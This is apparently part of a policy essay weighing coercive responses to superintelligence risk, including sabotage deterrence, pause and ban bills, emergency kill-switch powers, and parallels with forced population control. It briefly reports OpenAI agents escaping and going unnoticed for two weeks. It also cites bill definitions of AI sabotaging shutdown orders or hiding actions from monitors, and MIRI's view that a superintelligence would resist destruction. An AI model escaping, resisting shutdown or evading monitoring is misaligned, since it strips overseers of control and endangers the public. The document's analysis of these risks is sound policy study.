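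Which approach is safer depends largely on how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects a long series of advances, strong in some fields and weak in others, that never gives one country a monopoly worth going to war over. If he is right, hardened data centers would calm both sides. If AI that improves itself can produce a sudden leap, the same defenses would protect the country making that leap until nobody could stop it. Mazarr grants that leaders who believed a sudden leap was possible might be tempted to attack even if they were wrong.

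### Fear of conflict as enforcement

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make nearly the same assumptions as Hendrycks and colleagues but see less need for threats. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and want above all to survive. They argue that an American race to build it would therefore defeat its own purpose. China would keep up if its spies could steal the work, and would have reason to attack if they could not. The race would also leave less time to make the system controllable, and a system strong enough to overpower foreign armies would give the few people in charge of it the means to overthrow their democracy.

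Two governments that understood all this would both prefer that nobody build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. Unlike the players in a prisoner's dilemma, each side wants to keep its word as long as it expects the other to.

In their illustration, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Suppose a state believes that its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when *p* is greater than 1/9, so a state needs to be only a little over 11 percent confident that its rival will hold back. The points are invented, but they show why inspections would not have to be perfect if a race were disastrous for both sides.

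Another of their examples shows how restraint can fail. The United States thinks that building a superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control of it, and that holding back carries a 20 percent risk that China will build one, an outcome it considers just as bad. It therefore goes ahead. If inspections cut the risk of China building one to below 10 percent, the United States would hold back.

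Katzke and Futerman quote Yudkowsky's line about destroying a rogue data center. They answer that once leaders understand how dangerous a race would be for everyone, "the specter of such conflict may be enforcement enough". Governments would then not have to write airstrikes into a treaty or issue ultimatums.

Katzke and Futerman's proposal is the least coercive of those for keeping states from building superintelligence, but it still depends on force, because leaders would fear a conflict only if a rival might really attack. They leave that threat unspoken, whereas under MAIM, states would make it explicit. An unspoken threat avoids provoking anyone, but Yudkowsky's point that some wars begin because one government misjudges another counts against it.

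Their argument also depends heavily on what leaders believe. A president who was confident of finishing a superintelligence before anyone could react, and of controlling it, would value winning the race at far more than 2 points, and inspections alone would not deter him. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that their plan would become harder to verify if developers could train a superintelligence across many sites or with far fewer chips, a weakness MAIM shares.

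### Why the reception differed from Yudkowsky's

MIRI begins its critique of MAIM by quoting Yudkowsky's 2023 article, because both proposals include attacks on data centers. Critics had mocked Yudkowsky or accused him of wanting nuclear war. When *Superintelligence Strategy* came out, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, interviewed Hendrycks about it for the podcast *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). Specialists at RAND and elsewhere mostly asked whether the plan would work, and several thanked its authors for starting the discussion.

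The authors' standing probably helped. McKay's news report, *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, opens with their positions and presents the plan as a Cold War strategy. The plan's form may have mattered too. Yudkowsky asked governments to risk a nuclear exchange and said little about what they should try first, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues put airstrikes near the top of an escalation ladder and described them as something rival states would do anyway. Their stated reason, to keep another country from becoming dominant, was one that defense officials already accepted.

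A few people who work on AI policy offered similar explanations in an online discussion at the time, based on their own impressions. One, who worked in Washington, said that ruling out military force against a major security threat would be seen as a blunder there. Others noted that Yudkowsky had not mentioned an escalation ladder, and that worry about AI had become much more common since 2023.

The reaction to a September 2026 proposal suggests that credentials and timing do not fully explain how such ideas are received. In a report called "Superpowers and AGI", Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, urged the United States to prepare responses to Chinese AI development up to and including military strikes on data centers, according to the news summary *Former Obama Official* (lee_the_agent, 2026). The German technology site WinFuture called this a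 "crazy proposal" in the headline of *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026). Stokes had a security background and wrote when AI was already a major political issue, but the headline still presented his idea as a call for one side to bomb another, as critics had presented Yudkowsky's. This suggests that people accept talk of bombing data centers more easily when it sounds like a forecast, though a single headline is weak evidence and German technology readers are a different audience from Washington analysts.

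### Who would decide and who would pay

Sabotage would first harm AI companies and the people who work for them. A corrupted training run wastes money and time. An attack on a power supply could also cut off electricity to nearby homes, and a strike could kill technicians. If the target retaliated, people in both countries and beyond who had no part in the AI race could die.

Each government would authorize its own attacks. In the United States, the president must approve the CIA's covert actions and report them to congressional committees, but voters may never hear of them. China has no elected legislature that could object. MIRI's draft treaty would require an attacker to publish its reasons and face a review afterward, while the simplest form of MAIM would not require a government to explain itself.

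RAND's analysts called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description better fits a bid for total dominance, which they say other states could treat as an act of war, and that stopping such a bid is self-defense. Their reply is somewhat persuasive if a government really is about to gain power over everyone else. But the attacker would make that judgment itself, usually on secret evidence, and international law would probably not allow it to bomb a project that had harmed nobody. The attacker might also still be developing advanced AI. A state practicing MAIM could not show good faith as Yudkowsky's coalition would, by giving up what it forbade to others, so its rival would find it hard to tell self-defense from an attempt to get ahead.

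The threatened states would not have consented, though under the more developed form of MAIM they could negotiate the limits and inspections. Unlike the villagers India sterilized during the Emergency, they could also retaliate, which gives a government a strong reason to be careful about attacking a nuclear power. The threat of retaliation does not protect weaker countries, or countries outside the contest that would suffer from a war without having any say in the rules.

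MAIM does not depend on MIRI's forecast of extinction, but it does depend on other uncertain forecasts. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that one country would gain a decisive lead, since rivals could steal its models and might protect their nuclear forces well enough to keep them usable. An attacker would have to be confident that superintelligence would bring dominance and that the targeted project was close to building it.

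A government could stop a sabotage campaign at any time, and its target could usually restore a damaged model or buy new chips, but neither side could undo a missile strike or the retaliation for it.

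## Government-ordered pauses, bans and emergency shutdown powers

A government can stop AI companies in its own country by passing a law rather than using sabotage or missiles. It can fine or imprison people who break the law and let courts hear their appeals. Since 2023, campaigners have gone from asking companies for a short pause to asking legislatures for a permanent ban. Others would let development continue but give the government a way to shut down AI systems in an emergency.

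### From a six-month pause to a conditional prohibition

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, published the open letter that Yudkowsky discussed in TIME. The letter called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, during which laboratories would agree on safety rules that outside experts could audit. It proposed that governments impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. It did not propose penalties or an enforcement agency, or explain how to tell in advance whether an unfinished model would be more powerful than GPT-4.

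More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. No leading laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023. That October, President Biden issued a much milder order requiring developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

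The institute tried again in October 2025 with a much shorter statement. Its signatories included Bengio, fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. Enterprise AI World's *Several Top Names Call for Action* quotes the statement's central demand, a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would stay in place until scientists had reached a wide consensus that developers could build a superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the plan had "strong public buy-in".

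The pause proposed in 2023 could have ended after six months even if nobody had learned anything. A plain ban lasts until a legislature repeals it, for whatever reason. Under the 2025 statement, anyone who wants to build a superintelligence would first have to convince both scientists and the public. If nearly every expert thought a design was safe but most voters still feared losing their jobs to it, the prohibition would remain. MIRI's suggested conditions for ending the halt in its proposed treaty do not include public consent.

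The statement does not specify who decides whether its conditions have been met. A government eager to proceed could choose friendly experts and call their agreement a consensus, and opponents could cite a few dissenters to claim there was none.

Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, objects that nobody can prove a superintelligence safe without building one. According to Marketing AI Institute, he argues that a ban with these conditions would therefore need an officially approved place to build it. Governments, which already control armies and police forces, would then also control the most powerful technology ever made. Ball calls this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence".

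Signatories could concede that the conditions might never be met and say they would accept that. Regulators also approve some dangerous machines, such as nuclear reactors, before anyone switches them on, based on calculations and tests of their parts. But physicists understand reactors far better than anyone understands large AI models. Ball's worry is realistic, because MIRI's own plan for ending a halt finishes with a single monitored project.

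### Miotti's campaign for a treaty

Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion in June, Miotti (2026) argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. He repeated the call for a ban in TIME in September.

His ban would apply worldwide to AI that can "outsmart and overpower humans", according to the notes for the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*. *A Narrow Path*, a longer plan he published with several colleagues in 2024, aims to prevent anyone from building a superintelligence for twenty years. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defense think tank, suggests that Britain could start by banning this work domestically, then gather a coalition of states to prohibit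 it globally. By September, there were bills to ban superintelligence in both Britain and the United States, according to Perrigo (2026) in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed a moratorium on new data centers until Congress passed an AI safety law, and the U.S. Senate (2026) referred the bill to its commerce committee. On September 23, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced a bill aimed at AI itself.

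*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. Its definition covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

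The bill would also pause work on less capable systems, including any trained with 10²⁵ FLOP or more, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The pause would begin immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Any company building or selling advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that developers would have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a system to the public.

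The European Union also uses the 10²⁵ threshold to decide which models need extra safety checks. The threshold is close to the limit in the 2023 letter, since outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, 10²⁵ FLOP in September 2026 would accomplish as much as about 4.7 × 10²⁶ did in March 2023. A model just under the threshold could therefore be considerably more capable than GPT-4.

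A person who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution and the loss of its charter. The new department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence already built, though MIRI believes a superintelligence would resist.

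The sponsors rely heavily on the escape of OpenAI's agents in July. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says that more than 1,000 agents escaped and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. It also quotes promises by Meta and OpenAI to halt development if they could not keep their systems safe, and presents the bill as a way to hold the companies to those promises.

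Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of the present course was an existential catastrophe. But Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that also wants limits on AI, praised the sponsors but told reporters he preferred "a more measured approach".

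The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Casar has in mind a narrower "skinny bill" for the new Congress that would target recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI. He thinks some Republicans might support that bill.

This bill comes closer than the other proposals to Hardin's idea of mutual coercion, because an elected legislature would restrict its own country's companies. But the length of the pause would depend on the president, who could prolong it by leaving the department half-staffed or shorten it by rushing out weak rules.

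Some people who fear superintelligence would rather slow its development than ban it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and five co-authors want to spread it over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Vice President JD Vance read their group's earlier essay, *AI 2027*, and now belongs to the body advising Trump on AI policy.

### Powers to shut AI down in an emergency

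A shutdown power lets companies keep building AI until something goes wrong. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Representative Ted Lieu of California put forward in July, would require large AI companies to be able to cut off users and shut down their systems. It would apply to companies that sell access to AI, earn at least $500 million a year from it and run systems trained with more than $100 million of computing. MIRI estimates that 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1 million, so the bill's computing threshold is roughly 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the threshold in the Sanders bill.

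The secretary of homeland security could order a company to act after a "covered incident." These would include an AI system sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut it down, hiding its actions from a monitoring system, pursuing a goal its makers did not intend, or unexpectedly causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Incidents during structured testing would not count.

The company would have to obey the order while it appealed. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the request would count as refused if the secretary didn't answer within five days. It could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Penalties could reach $20 million a day for ignoring an order and $2 million a day for other violations, but the act itself would not impose prison terms.

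These penalties and appeals are much closer to ordinary regulation than the Sanders bill is. But the secretary could act only after an incident, which would be too late if the first serious one were a catastrophe from which people could not recover. A start-up that had raised billions of dollars but sold nothing would not be covered unless the secretary changed the definitions. The bill also sets no expiry date for an order.

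In October 2026 Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to advise him. It is led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and its other members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*), so the Force was not set up to deal only with AI that surpasses humans.

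The Force has 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to recommend what the federal government should do about AI. In an article for The Hill, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, Wasinger and Yang (2026) ask the Force to plan for an extinction-level emergency. Rob Wasinger worked in the first Trump administration, and Jianli Yang is a former political prisoner in China. They present the idea as an alternative to heavy regulation, with one "emergency brake" in place of thousands of rules.

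Their system has three parts:

- **Early warning.** Companies would have to report incidents, independent monitors would look for dangerous behavior, and whistleblowers would receive protection and rewards.
- **Domestic shutdown.** Officials could order a data center to stop dangerous work. Because data centers have backup generators, cutting the power would not be enough, so operators would have to be able to switch off their own equipment. Chips would include hardware that could verify their location and disable them on a lawful order.
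- **International isolation.** The United States could cut its networks off from dangerous AI operating abroad. It would coordinate with allies and set up a crisis channel with Beijing.

Wasinger and Yang would allow a shutdown only if an imminent existential threat had been independently verified and no safer alternative existed. Judges and Congress would review the order afterward, and it would expire automatically. They admit that a government could abuse such powers, but argue that societies constrain necessary powers by law instead of abolishing them. They do not propose a penalty for a company that refuses to comply.

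Wasinger and Yang expect that a threat might unfold in hours, but an independent body would first have to confirm that the threat could end civilization, which may be impossible in that time. The body might act too late if it demanded strong proof, but accepting weak proof would risk shutting down half the country's computing over a false alarm. A shutdown would also do little about a system that had already copied itself to computers elsewhere. Still, the plan could help with smaller accidents, and preparing it would restrict very few people.

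The NUS Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose* describes Jon Truby's similar proposal for a global plan, backed by the United Nations, with agreed warning signs, shutdown measures and a single authorized channel for communication. The plan would reduce the danger of countries' responses conflicting, but governments would first have to agree on who controlled the channel.

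### Writing a definition that courts can use

Reason objects that the Sanders bill would outlaw AI that people already use. The bill bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with one or more of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence. One trait is the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research. The sponsors' own press release says today's models can automate research to build smarter AI and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, another of the six traits.

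The main definition has the same problem. Existing systems already write software, translate languages and answer legal and medical questions, so a prosecutor could argue that they meet human standards "across a broad range" of tasks. Another precursor trait is the ability to deceive humans. The bill covers possession, so on a literal reading, a student who downloaded a freely available model might be breaking the law.

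The Sanders bill's list of traits is too vague for a criminal law. American courts can strike down a criminal statute if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, and the bill would punish reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Its supporters could reply that the traits describe exactly the abilities they fear, and that developers would find a way around any narrower list. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, but a court would look at the text rather than the sponsors' assurances.

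Other bills rely more on things officials can count. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would have the Energy Department evaluate systems trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Congress Docket, the bill also defines superintelligence, partly by long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance. Lieu's bill does not use the word and relies mostly on revenue, cost and harm.

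A developer can check a FLOP limit, like the thresholds in MIRI's treaty, before starting work, but may not learn what a model can do until training is over. The fairest arrangement would probably reserve prison for people who knowingly exceed a numerical limit and let a licensing agency regulate abilities, since the agency could revise its list without imprisoning developers who misjudged what a model would be able to do.

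### What China would do

A common argument against an American pause is that China would keep going. Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was far ahead. Daniel Castro, president of the technology policy think tank ITIF, argued in a statement that banning advances in AI would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, scientific progress and lower prices for American families (ITIF, 2026).

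The objection about China is serious if a Chinese company could catch up within about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimated. The pause would probably last longer than that, because the new department would have to hire all its staff and write its rules, and major federal rules often take more than a year.

Sanders answers with the example of Ronald Reagan, a fierce anticommunist who nevertheless negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. The bill would make international agreements and export controls official American policy. But Reagan did not dismantle his missiles before the Soviet Union agreed to do the same, whereas the bill would start the pause immediately. Going first might convince China that the United States was sincere, but it might also give China less reason to bargain. The sponsors could reduce this risk by tying a longer pause to similar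 limits in China.

Supporters of a global ban argue that no state would benefit from a technology that nobody can control. That is true if superintelligence cannot be controlled, but the argument will only deter governments that believe this, and Trump's speech suggests that he does not. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, accepts that some governments might be reckless enough to proceed and calls for monitoring and strict enforcement. A ban that begins as ordinary domestic law would then work abroad only with the inspections and threats in MIRI's treaty.

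Wasinger and Yang have a better answer for their own proposal, which is that China already regulates AI heavily, mostly to protect the Communist Party's control, and its developers have still advanced quickly. This suggests that a shutdown power would not ruin the American industry, but it is weak evidence about the effects of stopping work altogether.

On the lost benefits, UNSW BusinessThink's *Putting the regulatory brakes on the AI superintelligence race* points out that AI has already helped diagnose disease and speed up science without surpassing humanity. This is a fair defense of the 2025 statement, which does not restrict weaker AI. It is less convincing for the Sanders bill, because some of the medical advances Castro hopes for might come from models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

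### Whether existing law is enough

In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, Lind (2026) thinks that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with AI. He sees AI as many different tools and would have the authorities for medicine, commerce or national security regulate its uses in their own fields. He is also skeptical of industry self-regulation, because it has mostly succeeded where the possible harm to the public was small.

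Lind notes that Trump and Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, reached similar conclusions in September. Trump wrote that the existing criminal and civil justice system could catch bad conduct. Khan wrote that prosecutors can already charge companies and their chief executives over dangerous products. But she also supported new efforts alongside enforcement, so her position supports Lind's argument less than he suggests.

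Existing law covers some of what alarmed Congress. Breaking into another company's computers is already illegal, and prosecutors could investigate such cases without waiting for a new department. Lind's approach would also spare the many harmless uses of AI from a rule written for the worst case.

However, most of this law applies after the damage is done. A company can lose no more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to discourage it from taking a small risk of harm that exceeds its entire value. After an extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Regulators of particular fields may also have no authority over a model in training, which nobody is yet using for medicine, finance or anything else. Countries license nuclear plants in advance rather than relying on lawsuits alone to keep them safe. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely can reasonably accept Lind's view,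 but his approach offers little protection if the danger is real.

### Acting too early or too late

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, refused to sign the 2023 letter because he disagreed with its premise. That April he and the computer scientist Andrew Ng argued publicly against the pause, saying governments should regulate AI products but not research. In May 2024 he wrote that researchers needed the beginnings of a design for a system smarter than a house cat before urgently working out how to control AI much smarter than people. He compared the worry to demanding, in 1925, ways to control airliners that would cross oceans at nearly the speed of sound.

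LeCun's point was that engineers made jets safe by building them, studying failures and correcting the designs, and that nobody in 1925 knew enough to write useful rules for them. On this view, an AI ban written too early might forbid the wrong methods and would also stop some of the experiments that could show how to make AI safe.

LeCun's comparison with a house cat is less convincing now that AI systems do original mathematics and a growing share of AI research, though he could still say that they lack a cat's understanding of the physical world. His airliner analogy has a larger flaw. A crash kills hundreds of people and investigators learn from the wreckage, but if Yudkowsky is right, the first failure of a superintelligence would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

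Legislatures are also slow. The 2023 letter called for a halt at the level of GPT-4. Three and a half years later, Congress had a bill with roughly the same limit, which the companies had already far exceeded. If lawmakers wait until the danger is obvious, they may not have time to pass anything. But a law that imprisons researchers for work that turns out to be harmless does real damage while it is in force.

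LeCun's objection is therefore strongest against a permanent criminal ban and weakest against a shutdown power, which imposes little burden until someone uses it. But officials would still have to recognize when to use that power, and in July OpenAI took almost two weeks to notice what its own agents were doing.

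## Who authorizes the coercion and who consents to it

The six AI proposals differ from each other on legitimacy and consent about as much as they differ from the Indian and Chinese population programs. For example, a bill in Congress and a secret plan to melt every GPU treat the people they coerce very differently, though fear of extinction may motivate both.

| Measure | Whom it coerces | Who authorizes it | Limits and review | Can anyone undo it? |
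|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global surveillance | Everyone | A world government, a dominant state or a system of cooperation | Bostrom suggests approval by several independent bodies | Yes in principle, but a despot could make it permanent |
| Pivotal act | Everyone who owns or depends on advanced chips | The first developer, alone | The developer's own judgment | Only with the developer's permission |
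| Airstrikes on data centers | Countries that build forbidden clusters, including nonmembers | A coalition of governments | Diplomacy first; no outside review specified | No, if people die or a war begins |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Developers, chip owners, researchers and countries that refuse | The United States and China at first | Rules on when to attack; the council reviews attacks afterward | The council can lift the limits, but deaths are final |
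| MAIM | Rival states' AI projects | Each government for itself | Milder sabotage first; the rival may retaliate | Often for sabotage, not for missile strikes |
| Domestic bans and shutdown powers | Companies and researchers in one country | A legislature and the officials it empowers | Courts, appeals and elections | Yes, except for lost years of work or freedom |
| India's Emergency | Mostly poor men | An elected government ruling by emergency powers | Almost none until the 1977 election | For most of the men, no |
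| China's one-child policy | Couples, and women above all | Communist Party leaders | Some exemptions; no independent courts | Leaders could end the limit but not reverse its effects |

Only domestic laws in a democracy reliably leave the people they coerce with access to a vote, the courts and a free press. Formal approval is not enough. India's Parliament endorsed the Emergency in the summer of 1975, while many of the government's opponents were in jail. Maharashtra's state legislature passed a compulsory sterilization bill the next year, but it never took effect. Most of the men whom officials forced into surgery had broken no law.

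### Companies and chips, bodies and families

Most AI limits would take away property or forbid a kind of work, whereas India's campaign sterilized men and Chinese officials made women end pregnancies. Legal systems generally protect the body more strongly than property. A government can take land for a road if it pays the owner, but it cannot take a taxpayer's kidney, even if many patients need one. It could likewise buy a company's chips at a fair price, but paying a sterilized man would not give him the children he would have had.

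Family life also has special protection. In 1968, the year Ehrlich's book was published, governments at a United Nations conference in Tehran proclaimed that parents have a basic human right to decide the number and spacing of their children. Governments have not proclaimed a similar right to train very large AI models, although freedom of speech and research may protect some of the work that MIRI would ban.

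The people affected also differ in number and power. India sterilized around 8 million people during the Emergency, whereas the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. Those companies can hire lawyers and lobbyists to resist, while a laborer who needed a ration card had no comparable way to do so.

These differences are a good reason to reject a simple comparison with population control, but they apply to only some of the proposals. Bostrom's freedom tags would monitor everyone, even at home. An airstrike can kill a technician who had no say in what the data center did. Even under a ban on large training runs, patients could die waiting for a drug that better AI would have found, though no official would have picked them out or operated on them.

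### Whether Hardin's formula fits

Supporters of AI limits often stress public agreement, but the proposals require it at different points. The 2025 statement makes "strong public buy-in" a condition for building a superintelligence, but not for banning one. The Sanders bill would need majorities in both houses of Congress and normally the president's signature. MIRI's treaty would need the consent of governments, including some that their citizens cannot remove. A pivotal act or a campaign of sabotage would need no public agreement.

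Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join the treaty once they understand the danger. The coalition could offer them security and access to AI infrastructure, and could turn to economic sanctions if that failed. India's population control program shows how agreement reached this way can exclude the people it affects. Foreign lenders offered money and Indian officials took it, but the men who were sterilized had no say in the agreement. Scher and colleagues also suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions in stages, which would be slower but would give legislatures several chances to refuse.

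Hardin's formula was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". MIRI's treaty would make the coercion mutual, because the United States and China would have to obey the main limits themselves. Ehrlich's plan for vasectomies in India would not have been mutual, because it did not apply to American officials.

Showing that most of the people affected agree is much harder. A halt would affect all 8 billion people. The United States and China together have about 1.75 billion, or 22 percent. Of these two populations, only the Americans, about 4 percent of humanity, can vote their leaders out.

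If every country signed freely, the treaty would require broader consent than Hardin's standard, because a treaty normally binds only the states that accept it, while Hardin would let a majority bind a minority. But the draft also lets members attack a country that never signed and would have had no veto or vote. A citizen who opposes a tax, one of Hardin's models, can campaign to repeal it at the next election, but most members of MIRI's coalition would have no vote on the council that sets the rules.

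States might agree without being threatened. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that the perceived harm of uncontrolled AI is rising, so self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Such an agreement would be close to what Hardin had in mind, with governments in place of herdsmen. But it would reflect what rulers believe is good for their states, which their citizens may dispute. It would also leave out any government that still expected to win the race, and these are the governments the harshest measures are meant for.

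### Countries that never agreed

Several of the AI proposals are more coercive than the population movement was, in that they include threats to bomb other countries. American officials and the World Bank encouraged population control in India but did not threaten to bomb the country.

The idea of attacking a country for developing a dangerous technology is older than the current debate about AI. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024), a critique of existential risk research by two people who had worked in the field, cites Bostrom's earlier discussion of preemptive strikes. Bostrom imagined a country that insisted on developing tiny robots able to destroy the biosphere, outside any international control. He wrote that this decision "must be interpreted as an act of aggression" and could justify violating the country's sovereignty.

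If a country's AI project really is an act of aggression, other states don't need its consent to stop it by force, just as a police officer doesn't need a gunman's consent to disarm him. But the states using force would decide what counted as aggression, and only powerful states could act on that decision. Nigeria, for example, could not bomb a data center in Virginia, even if its leaders were sure that the work inside would kill everyone.

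People in less powerful countries may also want different things from AI. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Americans Really Don’t Want New AI Data Centers, Poll Suggests* describes a Public First survey of 15 large countries, in which support for new AI data centers was 74 percent in Nigeria and 65 percent in India, but only 26 percent in the United States. The survey suggests that Americans would poorly represent what Nigerians and Indians want. It is not evidence against MIRI's treaty, which would let most data centers keep running.

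### Risk that developers impose

Supporters of a halt answer the consent objection by arguing that AI developers lack consent too. Nigerians, for example, have no say in what OpenAI builds. If a superintelligence could kill everyone, companies that try to build one are exposing 8 billion people to a danger that almost none of them accepted and that nobody can escape by refusing to use a chatbot. On this view, developers are the ones who need permission, and a ban protects people who never gave it.

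Statements by the companies' own leaders make this charge hard to dismiss. Scher and colleagues quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who put the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, who wrote in 2015 that superintelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive has long treated a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death as about the most an industry should impose on members of the public. A 10 percent risk of extinction spread evenly over ten years gives each person about a 1 in 100 chance of dying each year, a hundred times that limit. A 1 percent risk over the same period would be ten times the limit.

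Hardin and Ehrlich made a similar argument about large families, which they said imposed burdens and dangers on people who had never agreed to them. That argument helped to excuse forced sterilization, so coercing people cannot be justified merely because they impose a risk.

The two cases still differ in how much harm one person could do. One more baby in India in 1975, when the country had about 600 million people, could not cause a famine. Any disaster would have come from the choices of millions of couples, so a government trying to prevent it by force had to coerce people on a huge scale. If MIRI is right, a single developer could kill everyone, and a government could stop a few developers without controlling millions of households. Having children is also central to many people's lives, so a state needs a much stronger reason to forbid it than to forbid a training run.

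AI companies could answer that people impose risks on strangers all the time. Every driver endangers pedestrians, and nobody could drive if each pedestrian had a veto. Instead, public bodies set speed limits and require licenses, even for drivers who are sure they drive well. A public body could also decide how much danger AI developers may create. People's lack of consent to the risk is a reason to give them this decision, but it does not settle whether they should choose a ban, a slower pace or the risk itself. Someone with a fatal illness might reasonably accept more danger from AI than a healthy person would.

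The argument also does not justify acting alone. A developer that carried out a pivotal act would be exposing everyone, without permission, to the failure of its own AI in order to stop others from imposing the same kind of risk. A coalition that risked nuclear war to destroy a data center would likewise endanger people in neutral countries who had agreed to neither the danger from AI nor the danger of war.

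### Emergency powers that outlast the emergency

Cremer and Kemp posted the first version of their critique in December 2021, fifteen months before Yudkowsky's article in TIME. They warn of "response risk", the danger that the response to a threat will itself do great harm. Governments in a crisis often claim powers that free them from courts and legislatures, then keep or extend those powers, a pattern Cremer and Kemp call the "Stomp Reflex". More fear makes stronger powers easier to justify, and people fear few things more than extinction.

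One of their examples is the Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the September 11, 2001 attacks. The National Security Agency later relied on it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans who were not suspected of anything. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed it. A democracy could correct the abuse, but only once the public knew about it. Monitoring of AI researchers might spread similarly, since intelligence agencies would do much of it in secret.

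Nuclear weapons are a closer parallel because people also feared that they would end civilization. Cremer and Kemp point out that the threat of sudden war led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack. It also led to far more secrecy, though they doubt this did much to stop the weapons from spreading. Supporters of emergency action on AI also cite the need for speed. MIRI's draft would let a member attack before the council reviewed the decision, and Wasinger and Yang would let officials shut down data centers before a judge reviewed the order.

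Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, found that the more advantages a constitution gives the executive in an emergency, the more people die in natural disasters of similar severity. They had not expected this, and their most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. They also found that human rights suffer more where it is easier to declare an emergency. These are correlations, and a flood is very different from a hostile AI, but the findings count against the assumption that a government with fewer restraints will protect people better.

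In 1975 India's government could declare an emergency because of an "internal disturbance", which could mean almost anything. A constitutional amendment in 1978 changed the condition to "armed rebellion" and required a two-thirds vote in Parliament within a month. India has not declared a national emergency since. An AI shutdown law could set similarly narrow conditions, although a two-thirds vote would take too long if a dangerous system could spread within hours.

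Other writers defend emergency powers. An essay in the New Statesman argues that democracies have survived crises only by repeatedly using undemocratic measures. In April 1861, Abraham Lincoln raised an army of 75,000 without congressional approval. The essay also mentions the Espionage Act of 1917, which the government used to imprison a presidential candidate. That law is still in force, so emergency powers may endanger a democracy a century later even if they helped save it.

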